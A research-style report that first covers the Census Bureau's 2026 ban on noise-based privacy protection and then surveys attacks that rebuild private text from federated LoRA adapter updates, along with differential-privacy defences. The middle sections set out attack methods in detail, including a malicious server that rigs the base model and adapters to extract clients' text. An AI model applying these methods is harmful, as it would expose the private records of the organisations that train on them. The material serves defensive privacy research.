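The survey's five-year estimates will be harder to protect because they cover places of every size. They pool five years of responses, so the 2025 edition will combine four years of data protected by the old methods with one year protected by the new ones. The first edition without any noise will cover 2025 to 2029. The Bureau normally publishes these estimates in December of the following year, which would be 2030, so its 2029 target probably refers to the data, not the publication date.

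For the 2030 census, the demonstration product will include a simulated version of the Bureau's confidential file, so outside researchers will be able to measure both the accuracy and the strength of the proposed protection. Before 2020, they could only compare the Bureau's output with the 2010 tables, which swapping had already altered.

### From Alabama to the Supreme Court

Opponents of the 2020 method had first challenged it in court. Alabama sued in 2021, before the Bureau had published any redistricting data protected by differential privacy. Sixteen states opposed the method in court, according to an article listed among the plaintiffs' exhibits in a *Notice of Evidentiary Submission* (2021). A three-judge court refused to block the method that June, and the Bureau released the redistricting file in August.

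A second suit followed in Florida in September 2025, nearly five years after the count. America First Legal, a conservative group co-founded by White House deputy chief of staff Stephen Miller, filed it for two Republican youth organisations and their presidents. Byron Donalds, a Republican congressman from Florida, joined them in November. According to News From The States, the plaintiffs claimed that unlawful statistical methods had distorted representation in Congress and diluted the votes of lawful citizens.

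The suit at first challenged both differential privacy and the imputation of missing data for group housing such as dormitories and prisons. Imputation uses statistics to fill in people or answers that the census failed to collect. Although the Trump administration would soon ban noise, its lawyers defended the 2020 census against the suit, as in the Department of Commerce's *Defendants' Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*.

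On February 3, 2026, a three-judge court dismissed the case because the plaintiffs had sued too late, according to All About Redistricting's *Univ. of S. Florida College Republicans v. Lutnick*. Two weeks later the plaintiffs filed a new complaint attacking "a broader set of imputation methods", according to the *Intervenors' Motion to Dismiss Plaintiffs' Third Amended Complaint* (2026), which an advocacy group for retired people and two individuals filed in defence of the census. On July 7, a month after the ban on noise, the court dismissed that complaint and refused to let the plaintiffs try again. It ruled that they lacked standing because they had not shown that the methods had harmed them in a way a court could remedy.

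The plaintiffs appealed directly to the Supreme Court, as a 1998 law on census cases allows. The questions presented in the Department of Justice's *Motion of the Federal Appellees to Affirm* are whether the plaintiffs have standing to challenge imputation and whether they sued in time. Neither concerns differential privacy. The justices were due to discuss the case in private on November 13, and the docket for *University of South Florida College Republicans v. Lutnick* (2026) listed no ruling by November 28. The Court is unlikely to settle whether the 2020 noise was lawful, a question the Alabama and Florida courts left open.

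### Did the noise move any House seats?

The Florida suit combined two methods with very different effects on representation. States receive House seats according to their total populations. Imputation can change those totals because it adds people the census missed. The Supreme Court accepted the Bureau's limited use of imputation in *Utah v. Evans* (2002).

Claims that differential privacy moved House seats from one state to another are wrong, because the Bureau kept the state totals exact. The timing also rules this out, because the Bureau announced the totals used to divide up the seats in April 2021 and did not set the final privacy budget for the redistricting file until June.

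Complaints about districts inside a state have more basis, because the Bureau did add noise to the populations of towns and blocks.

### The reasons for the ban

The order gives accuracy as its aim but cites no evidence that noise had made any particular product inaccurate. The fullest public explanation came on August 2 at the Joint Statistical Meetings, a conference in Boston. The under secretary for economic affairs, whose office had helped develop the policy, did not attend, so Census Bureau officials gave their own interpretation. They said the department wanted to maintain trust in federal statistics, and that noise changes the figures in ways that are hard to explain. They also said the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees federal statistics, had repeatedly raised concerns. Jarosz and colleagues, who summarised the session for data users, write that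 the officials supported this with anecdotes, not research.

Cook said the order was meant to state bluntly that the Bureau will "collect data and disseminate more or less what it's collected". Officials also argued that readers can see rounding and missing cells and take them into account. The argument has some force, because the 2020 tables show blocks with children but no adults, which is hard to defend to county residents. Desfontaines, a privacy researcher, thinks the noise angered people partly because it was more visible than the distortions in earlier censuses.

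Jarosz and colleagues suspect another motive. They point to leaked documents about the 2030 census that cite the order as a reason to stop collecting race, ethnicity and sexual orientation on the main census form. Hardy (2026, *Counted*) told a Harvard panel in October that the Office of Management and Budget was also reviewing proposals to treat noncitizens as nonresidents, add a citizenship question and roll back standards for data on race and ethnicity.

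The ban is technically connected to the plan to drop race and ethnicity, because a Bureau that can't add noise has a stronger reason to collect or publish less about race, whatever the order's purpose. The redistricting file sorted people into 2,016 categories, and without race and ethnicity there would be only 16. Race and ethnicity were also what the Bureau's simulated attacker inferred about people who stood out from their neighbours. Jarosz and colleagues call the order a pretext. The leaked documents support a narrower conclusion, that officials used the order as an argument once it existed.

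### Are rounded numbers more accurate?

Rounding or grouping makes a figure less precise but still true, and suppression leaves it out. The Data Foundation considers this an advantage over noise, which replaces true values with altered ones. But the order is also meant to give the public accurate information, and coarse figures can lead to larger errors when people use them.

Suppose a planner wants to know how many young children live in a flood zone made up of 250 neighbourhoods, each with 12 young children. The true total is 3,000. If the Bureau rounds each count to the nearest ten, the total comes to 2,500, an error of 500. If it instead adds noise with a standard deviation of 5 to each count, the errors mostly cancel and the typical error in the total is about 79. Probabilistic rounding would give a typical error of about 63, which suggests that randomness can keep a total accurate.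 The example favours noise because the counts are all alike, so rounding errs in the same direction every time. It also leaves out the bias that post-processing introduced in 2020.

The Association of Public Data Users, a group of people who work with government statistics, similarly writes in *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products" (DAO 216-26)* (2026) that modern methods are in many cases more accurate than older ones such as rounding, and that the order doesn't guarantee better data.

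Rounding on its own also does little to stop reconstruction. By Dinur and Nissim's 2003 argument, an outsider who had an answer about every possible group among 1,000 people, each rounded to the nearest ten, could still correctly reconstruct the data of at least 980 of them, because rounding puts each answer off by at most 5. No statistics office publishes that much, but the same reasoning explains why the Bureau will have to publish fewer tables as well as rounder numbers. Michael Hawes, the Bureau statistician who chaired the August session, said there would be consequences and called this "unavoidable."

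### A policy choice or a technical one?

The Data Foundation takes no position on whether the order should stand, but it rejects the idea that the order is simply an attack on statistics. It argues that accountable officials should decide how much risk to confidentiality is acceptable and how much accuracy to give up for protection, because these are value judgements. Statisticians should then decide which method meets that standard with the least loss of accuracy. Nick Hart, the foundation's president, argues that the Bureau confused the two kinds of decision by presenting its choice of ε as technical when it was a decision about acceptable risk. That criticism seems fair, since the Bureau raised ε largely in response to complaints about accuracy.

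The foundation sees the order as a policy decision about how far published figures may depart from the true ones. It concedes that the boundary between policy and method is unclear, since the law also gives statistical agencies the job of choosing their methods. Several speakers at the August session objected on this ground, accepting that officials may put accuracy first but saying that experts should decide whether to ban a technique.

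The objection is strong because the order sets no standard of accuracy. It forbids even the small amount of noise added to most state-level counts in 2020, typically about 3 people, but would allow the Bureau to round the same counts to the nearest thousand. An order based on accuracy alone could have set a maximum error for each product and let the agencies choose how to stay within it.

The process has drawn criticism too. The Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026) objects that the order took effect without public comment and overrode the agencies' technical expertise, which it believes has no precedent. The department treats the ban as an internal policy choice that needs no public review. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, asked whether the department had sufficient evidence and had consulted experts,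 according to Brookings' *What's the noise?*

### Less data or less protection

Small places could lose the most from the ban. In North Carolina, 59 per cent of towns and cities have no more than 2,500 residents, and 21 per cent of counties have fewer than 20,000. In *Federal Policy Will Limit the Public Data Available to NC Communities*, Quinterno (2026), who coordinates the state's data centre, expects coarsening and suppression to leave such places with much less information for planning, forecasting and calculating disease rates. The Association of Public Data Users adds that 33 counties in Kansas have fewer than 4,000 people, so even county figures may be hard to publish. Officials have pointed to secure research centres as another way to get detailed data, but a small rural county is unlikely to have staff who can use one.

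Desfontaines expects future releases to be either nearly useless compared with past ones or very unsafe. This is probably too pessimistic for products that already rely on suppression, such as most economic indicators, and the Bureau has said it won't discontinue any product because of the order. It is closer to the truth for block-level census tables, which the Bureau's 1980 suppression rules would largely have blanked out.

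The Association of Public Data Users reports that even critics of the 2020 method have deep concerns about the order banning noise. IPUMS, the data archive founded by the Bureau's critic Steven Ruggles, signed the September letter about the delayed survey. The letter describes noise infusion as a family of modern techniques that agencies have used for years. It asks the department to resolve the delay but doesn't ask it to withdraw the order. Someone can consistently believe that the Bureau added too much noise in 2020 and still want it to be able to swap records or add a little noise in 2030.

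The Bureau has not said how it will measure the remaining disclosure risk, and Hart lists the replacement for formal privacy accounting among the Bureau's unanswered questions. Rounding and suppression have no equivalent of adding up ρ across releases. The Bureau's principles for its 2030 research included tracking cumulative disclosure risk over time.

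## Can private text be rebuilt from adapter updates?

The Census Bureau attacked its own 2010 tables by treating each published count as an equation and solving for the records behind the counts. A server can attack a model update in a similar way, because each number in the update is a sum over the client's private text. Researchers have rebuilt most of the words in short sentences this way, even from LoRA adapters. Their experiments were far smaller than a case like a hospital training on thousands of long notes before it sends an update. Even if a client hides its updates completely, others can sometimes tell from the finished adapter which texts it was trained on.

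### Why a gradient contains the input

Language models split text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turn each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. A linear layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W. Let xᵢ be the layer's input for token i, and let gᵢ be the gradient of the prediction error with respect to the layer's output for that token. For a batch of T tokens, the gradient for W is

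g₁x₁ᵀ + g₂x₂ᵀ + … + g_T x_Tᵀ.

Each term is a table of products, with every number in gᵢ multiplied by every number in xᵢ, so every row of the total is a weighted sum of the inputs. The server doesn't know the weights, but it can still work out which inputs went into the sums.

Suppose a model knows four words and uses embeddings of three numbers:

| Word | Embedding |
|---|---|
| fever | (1, 0, 2) |
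| cough | (0, 1, 1) |
| rash | (1, 1, 0) |
| nausea | (0, 2, 1) |

A client trains on the text "fever cough", and the server receives a gradient with the rows (2, −1, 3) and (1, 3, 5). In both rows, the third number is the second plus twice the first. Each row is a weighted sum of the two words' embeddings, and because the rows are independent, they span the same plane as the embeddings. The embeddings of the client's words must therefore follow the same rule, which is true of "fever" and "cough" but not of "rash" and "nausea".

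DAGER, an attack that Ivo Petrov and colleagues published in 2024, applies this test to real models. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) restates the theorem behind it. If the batch has fewer tokens than an embedding has numbers, and the vectors gᵢ are linearly independent, the gradient's rows span exactly the same space as the inputs. BERT-base, a common small model, has embeddings of 768 numbers. A short sentence spans only a small part of the embedding space, so a wrong word will almost never fit by chance. DAGER tests every word in the vocabulary at the first layer. It then finds the order of the words that fit by using a deeper layer, where each input also depends on the earlier words.

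### What a low rank hides

In LoRA fine-tuning, the client freezes W and sends gradients only for A and B. The embedding layer is normally frozen too, which prevents the simple word leak that McMahan and colleagues described. The gradient for A is Bᵀ times the gradient for W, which combines that gradient's many rows into r rows. Because the input passes through A first, the gradient for B contains each input only after A has reduced it to r numbers.

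If the batch has no more than r tokens, the r rows can still span all the embeddings, and DAGER's test works. With more tokens, the test fails. In the example, an adapter of rank 1 might give the server only the row (3, 2, 8), which is the sum of the two earlier rows. Neither the embedding of "fever" nor that of "cough" is a multiple of that row, so the test rejects both words, even though the row is built only from their embeddings. LoRA usually starts with B at zero, which also protects the client a little because the first gradient for A is then zero.

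Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SHE-LoRA*, ran DAGER on adapters for OpenLLaMA-3B, a three-billion-parameter model. They used ROUGE-1, which scores the overlap between recovered and real words from 0 to 100, regardless of order. On snippets of 3 to 13 words, DAGER scored 90 with four texts in the batch, 81 with eight and 42 with sixteen. On texts of 14 to 27 words, the scores were 59, 19 and 1. These adapters had a rank of 256, far above the 16 to 32 common in federated work. At rank 16, DAGER should fail on anything much longer than one short sentence.

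The rank limits this test, but the update is still large enough to encode the text. An attacker who uses several layers together, or chooses the matrices, may be able to recover the text.

### A server that only observes

*Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (Feng, Chegne and colleagues, 2024) presents an attack called GRAB. The server starts with a random guess at the text and adjusts it until the gradient it would produce matches the client's gradient. It then rearranges the words to improve the match. Many clients train with dropout, which switches off a random part of the network at each step and makes the gradients harder to compare. GRAB therefore estimates which parts were off while it guesses the text.

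TIGER, an attack by Kalikman and colleagues, uses the same geometry as DAGER but replaces the yes-or-no test with a distance. It measures how far a guessed embedding lies from the space that the gradient's rows span, sums this distance over the first 15 layers, and adjusts the guess to reduce the total. In a model that reads from left to right, it recovers tokens one at a time. Rounding errors can make the correct token fail DAGER's strict test, but that token can still be TIGER's closest match.

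In both attacks, the server follows the training rules and only studies what it receives. Both use gradients of full weight matrices, which a client that fine-tunes adapters never sends. *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models* (2026) criticizes earlier work in general for the same reason and calls the risk from adapters underexplored.

### A server that alters the model

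Sami, Sen and Güler (2026), in *MineGrad*, get round the rank limit by letting the server cheat. In their setting the server supplies the frozen base model and sends out new adapter matrices each round. It tampers with both:

1. It changes the vectors that mark each token's position, so that every position has very large values in places of its own.
2. It sets the frozen layers to pass embeddings along unchanged, so the original text reaches every layer.
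3. It sets the adapter matrix next to the input (A in the notation used here) to zero and chooses the other so that a token at one chosen position dominates each of the r rows of A's gradient.
4. It assigns different positions to different layers. With a rank of 4, four layers reveal 16 tokens.
5. When the gradient arrives, it removes the known scaling and position values and looks up the nearest word.

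Step 3 reverses LoRA's usual starting point, so the gradient for A carries the text from the first round onward. In tests with RoBERTa-base, a relative of BERT, the attack rebuilt the text equally well from rank-2 adapters in several layers and from a rank-16 adapter in a single layer. A low rank therefore offers little protection against this server.

The altered model is useless for its real task. Sami and colleagues argue that a phone user wouldn't notice, because training runs in the background and the server needs only one round. It would be harder to deceive a group of hospitals fine-tuning a public model, because each can download the model from its developer and compare a checksum, a short code that changes if any weight changes. They can't make this check if the operator supplies its own base model. The attack also depends on the position vectors that BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 add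 to their embeddings. Llama models encode position inside the attention layers instead, so the server would need another way to mark the tokens.

### Short sentences and real training

The table shows each attack's results on a small batch and on the largest batch tested. The first three rows are ROUGE-1 scores, and the last is the share of tokens recovered.

| Attack | Server | Gradients used | Model | Length of each text | Small batch | Largest batch |
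|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAGER, run by Liu and colleagues | Observes | Adapters, rank 256 | OpenLLaMA-3B | 3–13 words | 90 (4 texts) | 42 (16 texts) |
| GRAB | Observes | All layers except embeddings | BERT-base | 5–9 words | 88 (1 text) | 40 (128 texts) |
| TIGER | Observes | Full query matrices | Gemma 3 4B | 16 tokens | 99 (1 text) | 92 (8 texts) |
| MineGrad | Alters base model and adapters | Adapters, rank 4 | RoBERTa-base | 16 tokens | 98–100% (8 texts) | 42–52% (64 texts) |

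Recovering words is easier than recovering sentences. In the batch of 128 texts, GRAB's score for pairs of neighbouring words was only 14. In large batches, MineGrad finds which words were at each position but not which of them belong to the same text. If the texts are medical notes, a list of words that includes a surname and a diagnosis could still do harm, even without the full sentences.

All of these tests use the gradient from a single step on a single batch. In ordinary federated training, a client takes many steps before it sends anything. If a hospital trains on 1,000 notes of 500 tokens each, its update combines 500,000 token inputs. These include thousands of distinct words, far more than the rank of any usual adapter. Kalikman and colleagues point out that the signal disappears even in full gradients once the number of tokens reaches the length of an embedding, because the rows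 then span the whole space and every word passes the test. Popular optimisers also rescale each weight's change separately, so the update is no longer a simple sum over tokens. Liu and colleagues consider attacks on weight changes, rather than gradients, highly inaccurate and impractical for large models.

Current methods seem unlikely to reconstruct text word for word from a large client's update. The risk is higher for a small clinic that trains on a dozen short notes or a consortium that exchanges gradients after every batch.

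### Noise, rounding and clipping

Simple defences that stopped one attack have tended to fail against later ones. When Kalikman and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 to each number in Gemma's gradient, DAGER's score on a single text fell from 94 to zero, but TIGER still scored 97. Storing the gradient in a 16-bit format, which halves its size, also cut DAGER's score to zero. TIGER's score with four texts fell only from 99 to 95, so an operator who had tested only DAGER would have wrongly concluded that rounding was enough.

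The same thing happened with pruning, in which the client sets the smallest numbers in its gradient to zero. When the client pruned 75 per cent of the gradient, the score of the best attack before GRAB dropped from 76 to 28, but GRAB scored 89. GRAB still scored 86 when the client pruned 99 per cent, and pruning that much seriously damaged the model.

Stronger noise, with a standard deviation of 0.001, lowered TIGER's score to 71 for one text and 19 for eight. Gemma's accuracy in a separate test held up until the noise exceeded about 0.01. Kalikman and colleagues did not test TIGER against noise between these levels, which apparently would barely have reduced accuracy. They describe their setting as defended by differential privacy, but they added the noise without clipping, so it gives no ε.

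Feng, Chegne and colleagues did clip the gradients first, and calculated ε values between about 2.4 million and 11 billion. Values that large give no meaningful privacy guarantee. Even so, the model's task score, where 1 is perfect and 0 is guessing, fell from 0.77 to 0.25 at the noisiest setting. They conclude that noise can't stop GRAB without ruining the model. Their results support this only for noise spread over all of BERT's weights, and don't show that any attack works at an ε of 10 or 20.

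MineGrad still worked when noise with a standard deviation of 1 was added, because the server had rigged the model to produce gradients much larger than the noise. When Sami and colleagues clipped the gradients to 1 instead, the attack failed. Clipping alone may not be a lasting defence, because it keeps the update's direction, and the server knows how large its own position marks should be, so it could undo the scaling. Clipping and noise together are a much stronger defence. If the client clips the whole update to a length of 1 and then adds noise with a standard deviation of 1, the noise in a single row of 768 numbers has a length of about 28.

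### Defences without a formal guarantee

Secure aggregation protects against an attacker who only observes in the same way a larger batch does, because ten clients with four texts each produce the same kind of gradient as one client with forty. The attacks in the table get weaker as batches grow, so the protection increases gradually with the number of clients and is smallest in a consortium of three or four.

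A server that alters the model can defeat secure aggregation. In an attack by Sami and colleagues, the server sent the rigged adapter to the client it was targeting and adapters made up of zeros to everyone else. The gradient for each adapter matrix contains the other matrix as a factor, so clients with two zero matrices return zeros, and the sum is the target's gradient. The server could recover text from two clients at once by using different layers for each. It recovered every token of 16-token texts and about 80 per cent of 32-token texts, and the result was the same with 25 clients as with 100. Clients could block this version by comparing checksums of the adapters they receive before training, though that is much harder with a million phones than with five hospitals.

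Homomorphic encryption can also hide the updates, since it lets a server add up encrypted numbers without reading them. It is slow, so SHE-LoRA, a method by Liu and colleagues, encrypts only the few columns of A that matter most to the model. The clients agree through the server on a common set of columns. With a single column encrypted, DAGER's score fell to zero for batches of eight and sixteen texts, but it still reached 66 with four short texts. The attack failed altogether once they encrypted more than 0.125 per cent of the parameters. In a five-round test, encrypting a tenth of the parameters took 262 seconds, compared with more than four hours for an earlier method.

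These results apply to DAGER as published. An attacker who worked out which columns were missing could leave the same positions out of every candidate embedding and run the test on the rest, which would still obey the same rule. SHE-LoRA shuffles the columns to make this harder, but Liu and colleagues did not report a test against an attacker who adapts. All clients also share one decryption key, so a single client could undo the protection by passing the key to the server.

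In *Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation*, Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026), several of whom helped develop GRAB, change the text instead of the update. Before training, each client replaces every token with another that has a similar embedding but a different meaning, excluding near-synonyms and other forms of the same word. From the remaining candidates, it picks the substitutes that keep the model's internal outputs closest to those for the real text. The strongest attacks then recovered fewer than 2 per cent of the original tokens. Models tuned on the altered text, including Llama and Gemma models with rank-8 adapters, performed about as well as models tuned on the real text.

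The protection also reportedly held against attackers who knew the method and its settings. But no theorem limits what a better attack could recover, and the substitutes are designed to preserve the model's internal outputs, which might help an attacker reconstruct the original text. The tests used sentiment, topic labels and sentences of fewer than 30 words. Replacing a drug's name with an unrelated word might do more harm to a model that has to learn which dose goes with which drug.

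### The finished adapter

Secure aggregation and encryption protect an update only until the server combines it with the others. Every client then receives the combined adapter in readable form to continue training, and anyone to whom the consortium later gives the model can read it too. Differential privacy also limits what the combined adapter can leak if noise is added during training, because the finished adapter is then post-processing of protected updates.

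An adapter can reveal whether a particular text was in its training data. Trying to determine this is called membership inference, and it matters when the dataset itself is sensitive, such as the records of an HIV clinic. *LoRA-Leak* (2025) tested fifteen membership inference attacks on three language models and three tasks. Five of them compare how well the base model and the fine-tuned model predict a text. An unusually large improvement after fine-tuning suggests that the text was in the training set. An adapter doesn't work without its base model, so anyone who can run the adapter also has the base model needed for this comparison.

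With cautious training settings, the attacks reached an AUC of 0.775. This is the probability that an attack scores a random training text above a random outside text, and guessing would give 0.5. If the scores followed two normal curves of equal width, an attacker who accepted a 1 per cent false alarm rate would detect about 10 per cent of the training texts. The leak is clear on average, but an attacker would still be far from certain about any one patient.

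An adapter might also repeat its training text word for word, though the evidence is mixed. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) found models fine-tuned with LoRA highly resistant to extraction, even under a loose definition of memorisation. The attacker in that study could not see the weights and prompted the model with only a marker for the start of a text. A consortium member can mount a stronger attack, because it has the weights and may know how another hospital's notes begin. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize* (2026) cautions that findings of low leakage from LoRA depend on the attack, and that stronger attacks keep appearing.

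How a client trains also makes a large difference. In *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026), LoRA models still memorised a substantial amount after 20 passes over the data. Joining short examples into long sequences reduced memorisation so sharply that there was too little left to study. Many teams already join examples to save computing time, so this may be an easy precaution, though it doesn't guarantee privacy.

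Limited capacity is unlikely to prevent an adapter from memorising text. If each number in a rank-16 adapter could store just one bit, adapters on 64 matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 could hold about a million characters, or roughly 170,000 words. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize* distinguishes this capacity, measured on random data, from what an adapter stores about its examples when it learns a real task.

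These experiments did not use federated averaging, which may reduce how much of any one client's text the model memorises. But a client trains on the same data in every round, so eight rounds of two local passes make 16 passes, not far below the 20 that produced substantial memorisation.

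## How is noise added to low-rank adapters, and what does it cost?

Clipping and noise limit what someone can learn from a client's update and from the finished adapter, but they reduce accuracy. In published experiments, some private adapters score within two points of non-private ones, while others score less than half as high.

### Clip, add noise, average

Most private training of neural networks uses an algorithm called differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. One step runs as follows:

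1. Take a batch of records and compute the gradient for each record separately.
2. Clip each gradient to a fixed length C. With C = 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to a fifth of its size, and one of length 0.4 stays as it is.
3. Add up the clipped gradients, and add normal noise to every number in the sum. The noise has a standard deviation of C times the noise multiplier.
4. Divide by the batch size and update the weights.

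With low-rank adapters, training computes gradients only for the adapter matrices A and B. If the privacy guarantee protects single records, each client clips its gradients and adds noise at every local training step. If it protects whole clients, each client trains as usual, and the clipping and noise apply to its finished update.

Lowering the clipping threshold C reduces the noise proportionally, but it also shortens more gradients, which distorts their average because only gradients longer than C shrink. Unlike the noise, this distortion doesn't average out to zero over many steps.

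### How long is the noise?

Suppose a consortium fine-tunes a model with 7 billion weights by adding rank-16 adapters to two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices in each of 32 layers. Each adapter has 131,072 numbers, so a client's update has about 8.4 million.

Noise with a standard deviation of C on each of d numbers has a length of about C√d. At a noise multiplier of 1, the noise in the sum is therefore about 2,900 times the clipping length. Each client's update is at most one clipping length long, so the average of the updates is too.

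| Noise, in clipping lengths | Adapters (8.4 million numbers) | All 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| In the sum | 2,900 | 84,000 |
| In the average of 10 clients | 290 | 8,400 |
| In the average of 1,000 clients | 2.9 | 84 |

Training adapters makes the noise about 1/29 as long as it would be if the consortium trained every weight, but with ten clients it is still hundreds of times longer than the signal. Adapters used in practice are often larger. In *FedAttr* (2026), a study of federated fine-tuning without differential privacy, ten clients train rank-64 adapters on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, and each sends 24.1 million numbers. At the same noise level, the noise in the average would be about 490 times the clipping length.

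Training may still work despite these ratios, because the noise spreads evenly over millions of directions while the clients' common signal points in one. With ten clients, the noise along that direction is about a tenth of a clipping length in each round. If the clients' updates kept pointing the same way for 100 rounds, the signal would add up to 100 clipping lengths and the noise in that direction to about one.

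The remaining noise pushes the weights in directions unrelated to the task. How much harm it does depends on the shape of the loss, the prediction error as a function of the weights. Let η be the learning rate (the factor that sets the size of each step), g the average gradient and s the standard deviation of the noise in each number of the average. The expected change in the loss from one step is approximately

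−η|g|² + (η²/2) · (gᵀHg + s² · tr H).

H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the loss curves, and tr H is the sum of the curvatures in all directions. The noise appears only in the last term. On average, it does no harm where the loss is flat and a lot where the loss curves sharply. The benefit of a step is proportional to η and the harm to η², so a learning rate ten times smaller reduces the benefit by a factor of ten and the harm by a factor of a hundred. But the model then needs more steps, and each step adds to the privacy loss.

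The unit of privacy matters even more than the size of the adapter. The ten clients in *FedAttr* hold about 208,000 records in total. If the guarantee protected single records rather than whole clients, and all the records went into one batch, the noise in the average would be 0.024 clipping lengths instead of 490. But the clients would have to exchange gradients after every step, losing the communication savings of long local training.

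### Two noisy matrices

LoRA has a problem of its own, because the model uses the product BA and noise goes into both factors. If E_A and E_B are the noise in the two matrices, the model gets

(B + E_B)(A + E_A) = BA + B E_A + E_B A + E_B E_A.

If B = 2 and A = 3, their product is 6. Adding noise of 0.5 to each factor makes the last three terms 1, 1.5 and 0.25, for a result of 8.75. With ten times the noise, the first two of those terms grow tenfold, to 10 and 15, and the third grows a hundredfold, to 25.

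Let s now be the standard deviation of the noise that has built up in each entry of A and B. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix and rank 16, the last, double-noise term has a length of about 16,384 · s², while noise of the same size on the full matrix would have a length of 4,096 · s. The two are equal at s = 0.25, or one divided by the square root of the rank. Above that level, the double-noise term is larger than noise on the full matrix, and the adapter loses its advantage. *Rethinking LoRA for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning in Large Models* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) shows the same crossover in a simulation with a 1,024-by-1,024 matrix.

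The simplest remedy, a method called FFA-LoRA, freezes A at its random starting values and trains only B, which removes two of the three noise terms. However, the adapter can then respond only to the 16 input directions, out of 4,096, set by A's starting values. On average, 16 random directions capture 0.4 per cent of any fixed change to the matrix, measured by squared length.

Results without privacy suggest that freezing A is only a mild handicap, though one would expect a severe one. These results come from papers that propose alternatives to freezing A and treat the handicap as severe. In tests by Liu and colleagues (a different group from the one that developed SHE-LoRA), freezing A lowered scores by 1.6 and 0.6 points on two image tasks and raised the average on four language tasks by 0.9. On maths problems, Wen and colleagues found 48.4 per cent correct with A frozen and 48.5 per cent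 without.

### Three ways to train both matrices

FedASK, the method of Wen and colleagues, noises only B but lets the server update both matrices. One round works like this:

1. The server sends out A, B and a random matrix Ω with a few more columns than the adapter's rank.
2. Each client k keeps A fixed and trains B on its own records, with clipping and noise, which gives B_k.
3. Each client sends the product B_k A Ω. This is a sketch, a thin matrix that preserves the essential content of the much larger B_k A.
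4. The server adds up the sketches, computes a set of perpendicular directions Q that spans the sum, and sends Q back.
5. Each client sends a second sketch, made by projecting its B_k A onto Q.
6. The server adds up the second sketches and splits the result into a new B and a new A by singular value decomposition, a standard way to break a matrix into components ordered by size.

The two sketches let the server recover the exact average of the clients' products, avoiding the cross terms that come from averaging the A and B matrices separately. In tests without noise, the direction of FedASK's update matched that of the true average, with errors of about one in ten million.

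But under differential privacy, FedASK is still limited by its frozen A. All clients hold the same A, so their products sum to (B₁ + B₂ + …)A, and every row of that sum is a combination of A's rows. The server's decomposition can rotate and rescale those rows but can't add a new direction, so the private version of FedASK searches the same space as FFA-LoRA. If it does better, the reason is probably the rescaling, which changes how strongly the adapter learns in each direction.

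In LA-LoRA, Liu and colleagues instead have each client train B in odd local steps and A in even ones, so it never adds noise to both at once. The double-noise term remains, because B still contains the noise from the first step when the second step adds noise to A. But the client computes its second gradient using the noisy B, so training can partly correct for that noise.

LA-LoRA also smooths the noisy gradients. It replaces each number with a weighted average of itself and its four nearest neighbours in the same row or column, with weights of 1/16, 4/16, 6/16, 4/16 and 1/16. This roughly halves the standard deviation of independent noise, and because it is post-processing, it does not weaken the privacy guarantee.

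In *DP-FedLoRA* (Xu, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025), each client trains both matrices without noise, then clips A and B separately and adds noise to each, with a separate ε for each matrix. The server stacks the clients' matrices side by side instead of averaging them, which also avoids cross terms between clients. However, each client's noisy A and B are still multiplied together, so their noise is too. When Xu and colleagues raised the rank from 8 to 128, the variance of the noise in the product rose sixteenfold, from 38 to 606.

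DP-FedLoRA adds half the noise that its stated ε requires. It sets the sensitivity of each matrix equal to the clipping length C, but two matrices clipped to that length can differ by up to 2C if they point in opposite directions. With the correct noise, the guarantee would cover all of a client's data, not only the single record that Xu and colleagues claim, because the method clips the client's finished matrices.

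### Language results

The table compares private and ordinary training using the same method. All three groups define the unit of privacy as one record. The LA-LoRA row uses an uneven split of the data among clients, for which Liu and colleagues give both private and ordinary results.

| Method | Model | Clients (per round) | ε | Test | Without privacy | With privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
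| FedASK | Llama 2, 7 billion | 10 (2) | 1 | MMLU, general knowledge | 46.2 | 45.8 |
| FedASK | Llama 2, 13 billion | 10 (2) | 1 | GSM8K, school maths | 50.0 | 22.7 |
| FedASK | Llama 2, 13 billion | 10 (2) | 6 | GSM8K, school maths | 50.0 | 27.7 |
| LA-LoRA | RoBERTa-base, 125 million | 20 (4) | 1 | Average of four sentence-classification tasks | 88.4 | 86.6 |
| DP-FedLoRA | Llama 2, 7 billion | 20 (2) | 25 | MMLU, general knowledge | 44.6 | 42.5 |
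| DP-FedLoRA | Llama 2, 7 billion | 20 (2) | 25 | CRASS, "what if" questions | 38.1 | 22.7 |

The encouraging MMLU results are weak evidence that the private adapters learned much, because Llama 2 learned most of what MMLU tests before fine-tuning. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned their 7-billion-parameter model on about 15,000 general instructions, which are unlikely to teach it much of that knowledge. A model whose private adapter learned almost nothing could still score well.

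GSM8K is a better test because the clients trained on worked maths problems, which gave the model something to learn. FedASK scored 50 without privacy but only 22.7 at ε = 1. The 46 per cent improvement that Wen and colleagues report in their introduction is relative to plain federated averaging, which scored 15.5 under the same privacy budget. Raising ε from 1 to 6 recovered only five of the 27 points FedASK lost, so the loss may come less from the amount of noise than from clipping, or from keeping A fixed during local training.

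LA-LoRA's drop of 1.8 points is small, and its private score is still above the 85.9 that ordinary federated LoRA reached without noise. The tasks are also among the easiest for private training, because the model only chooses between two or three labels, such as positive or negative, and the public datasets have between 67,000 and 393,000 training examples. Liu and colleagues also tested a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on the same tasks at ε = 1. LA-LoRA averaged 89.4 against 88.1 for plain private LoRA, but they report no score without privacy for comparison.

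LA-LoRA's ε of 1 applies to outsiders who see the final model. Under Liu and colleagues' formula, the ε against the server is larger by a factor of √(N/q), where N is the number of clients and q is the share that takes part in each round. With 20 clients and a fifth of them taking part, an ε of 1 becomes 10. This weaker guarantee matters to a consortium that adds noise because it doesn't trust the server.

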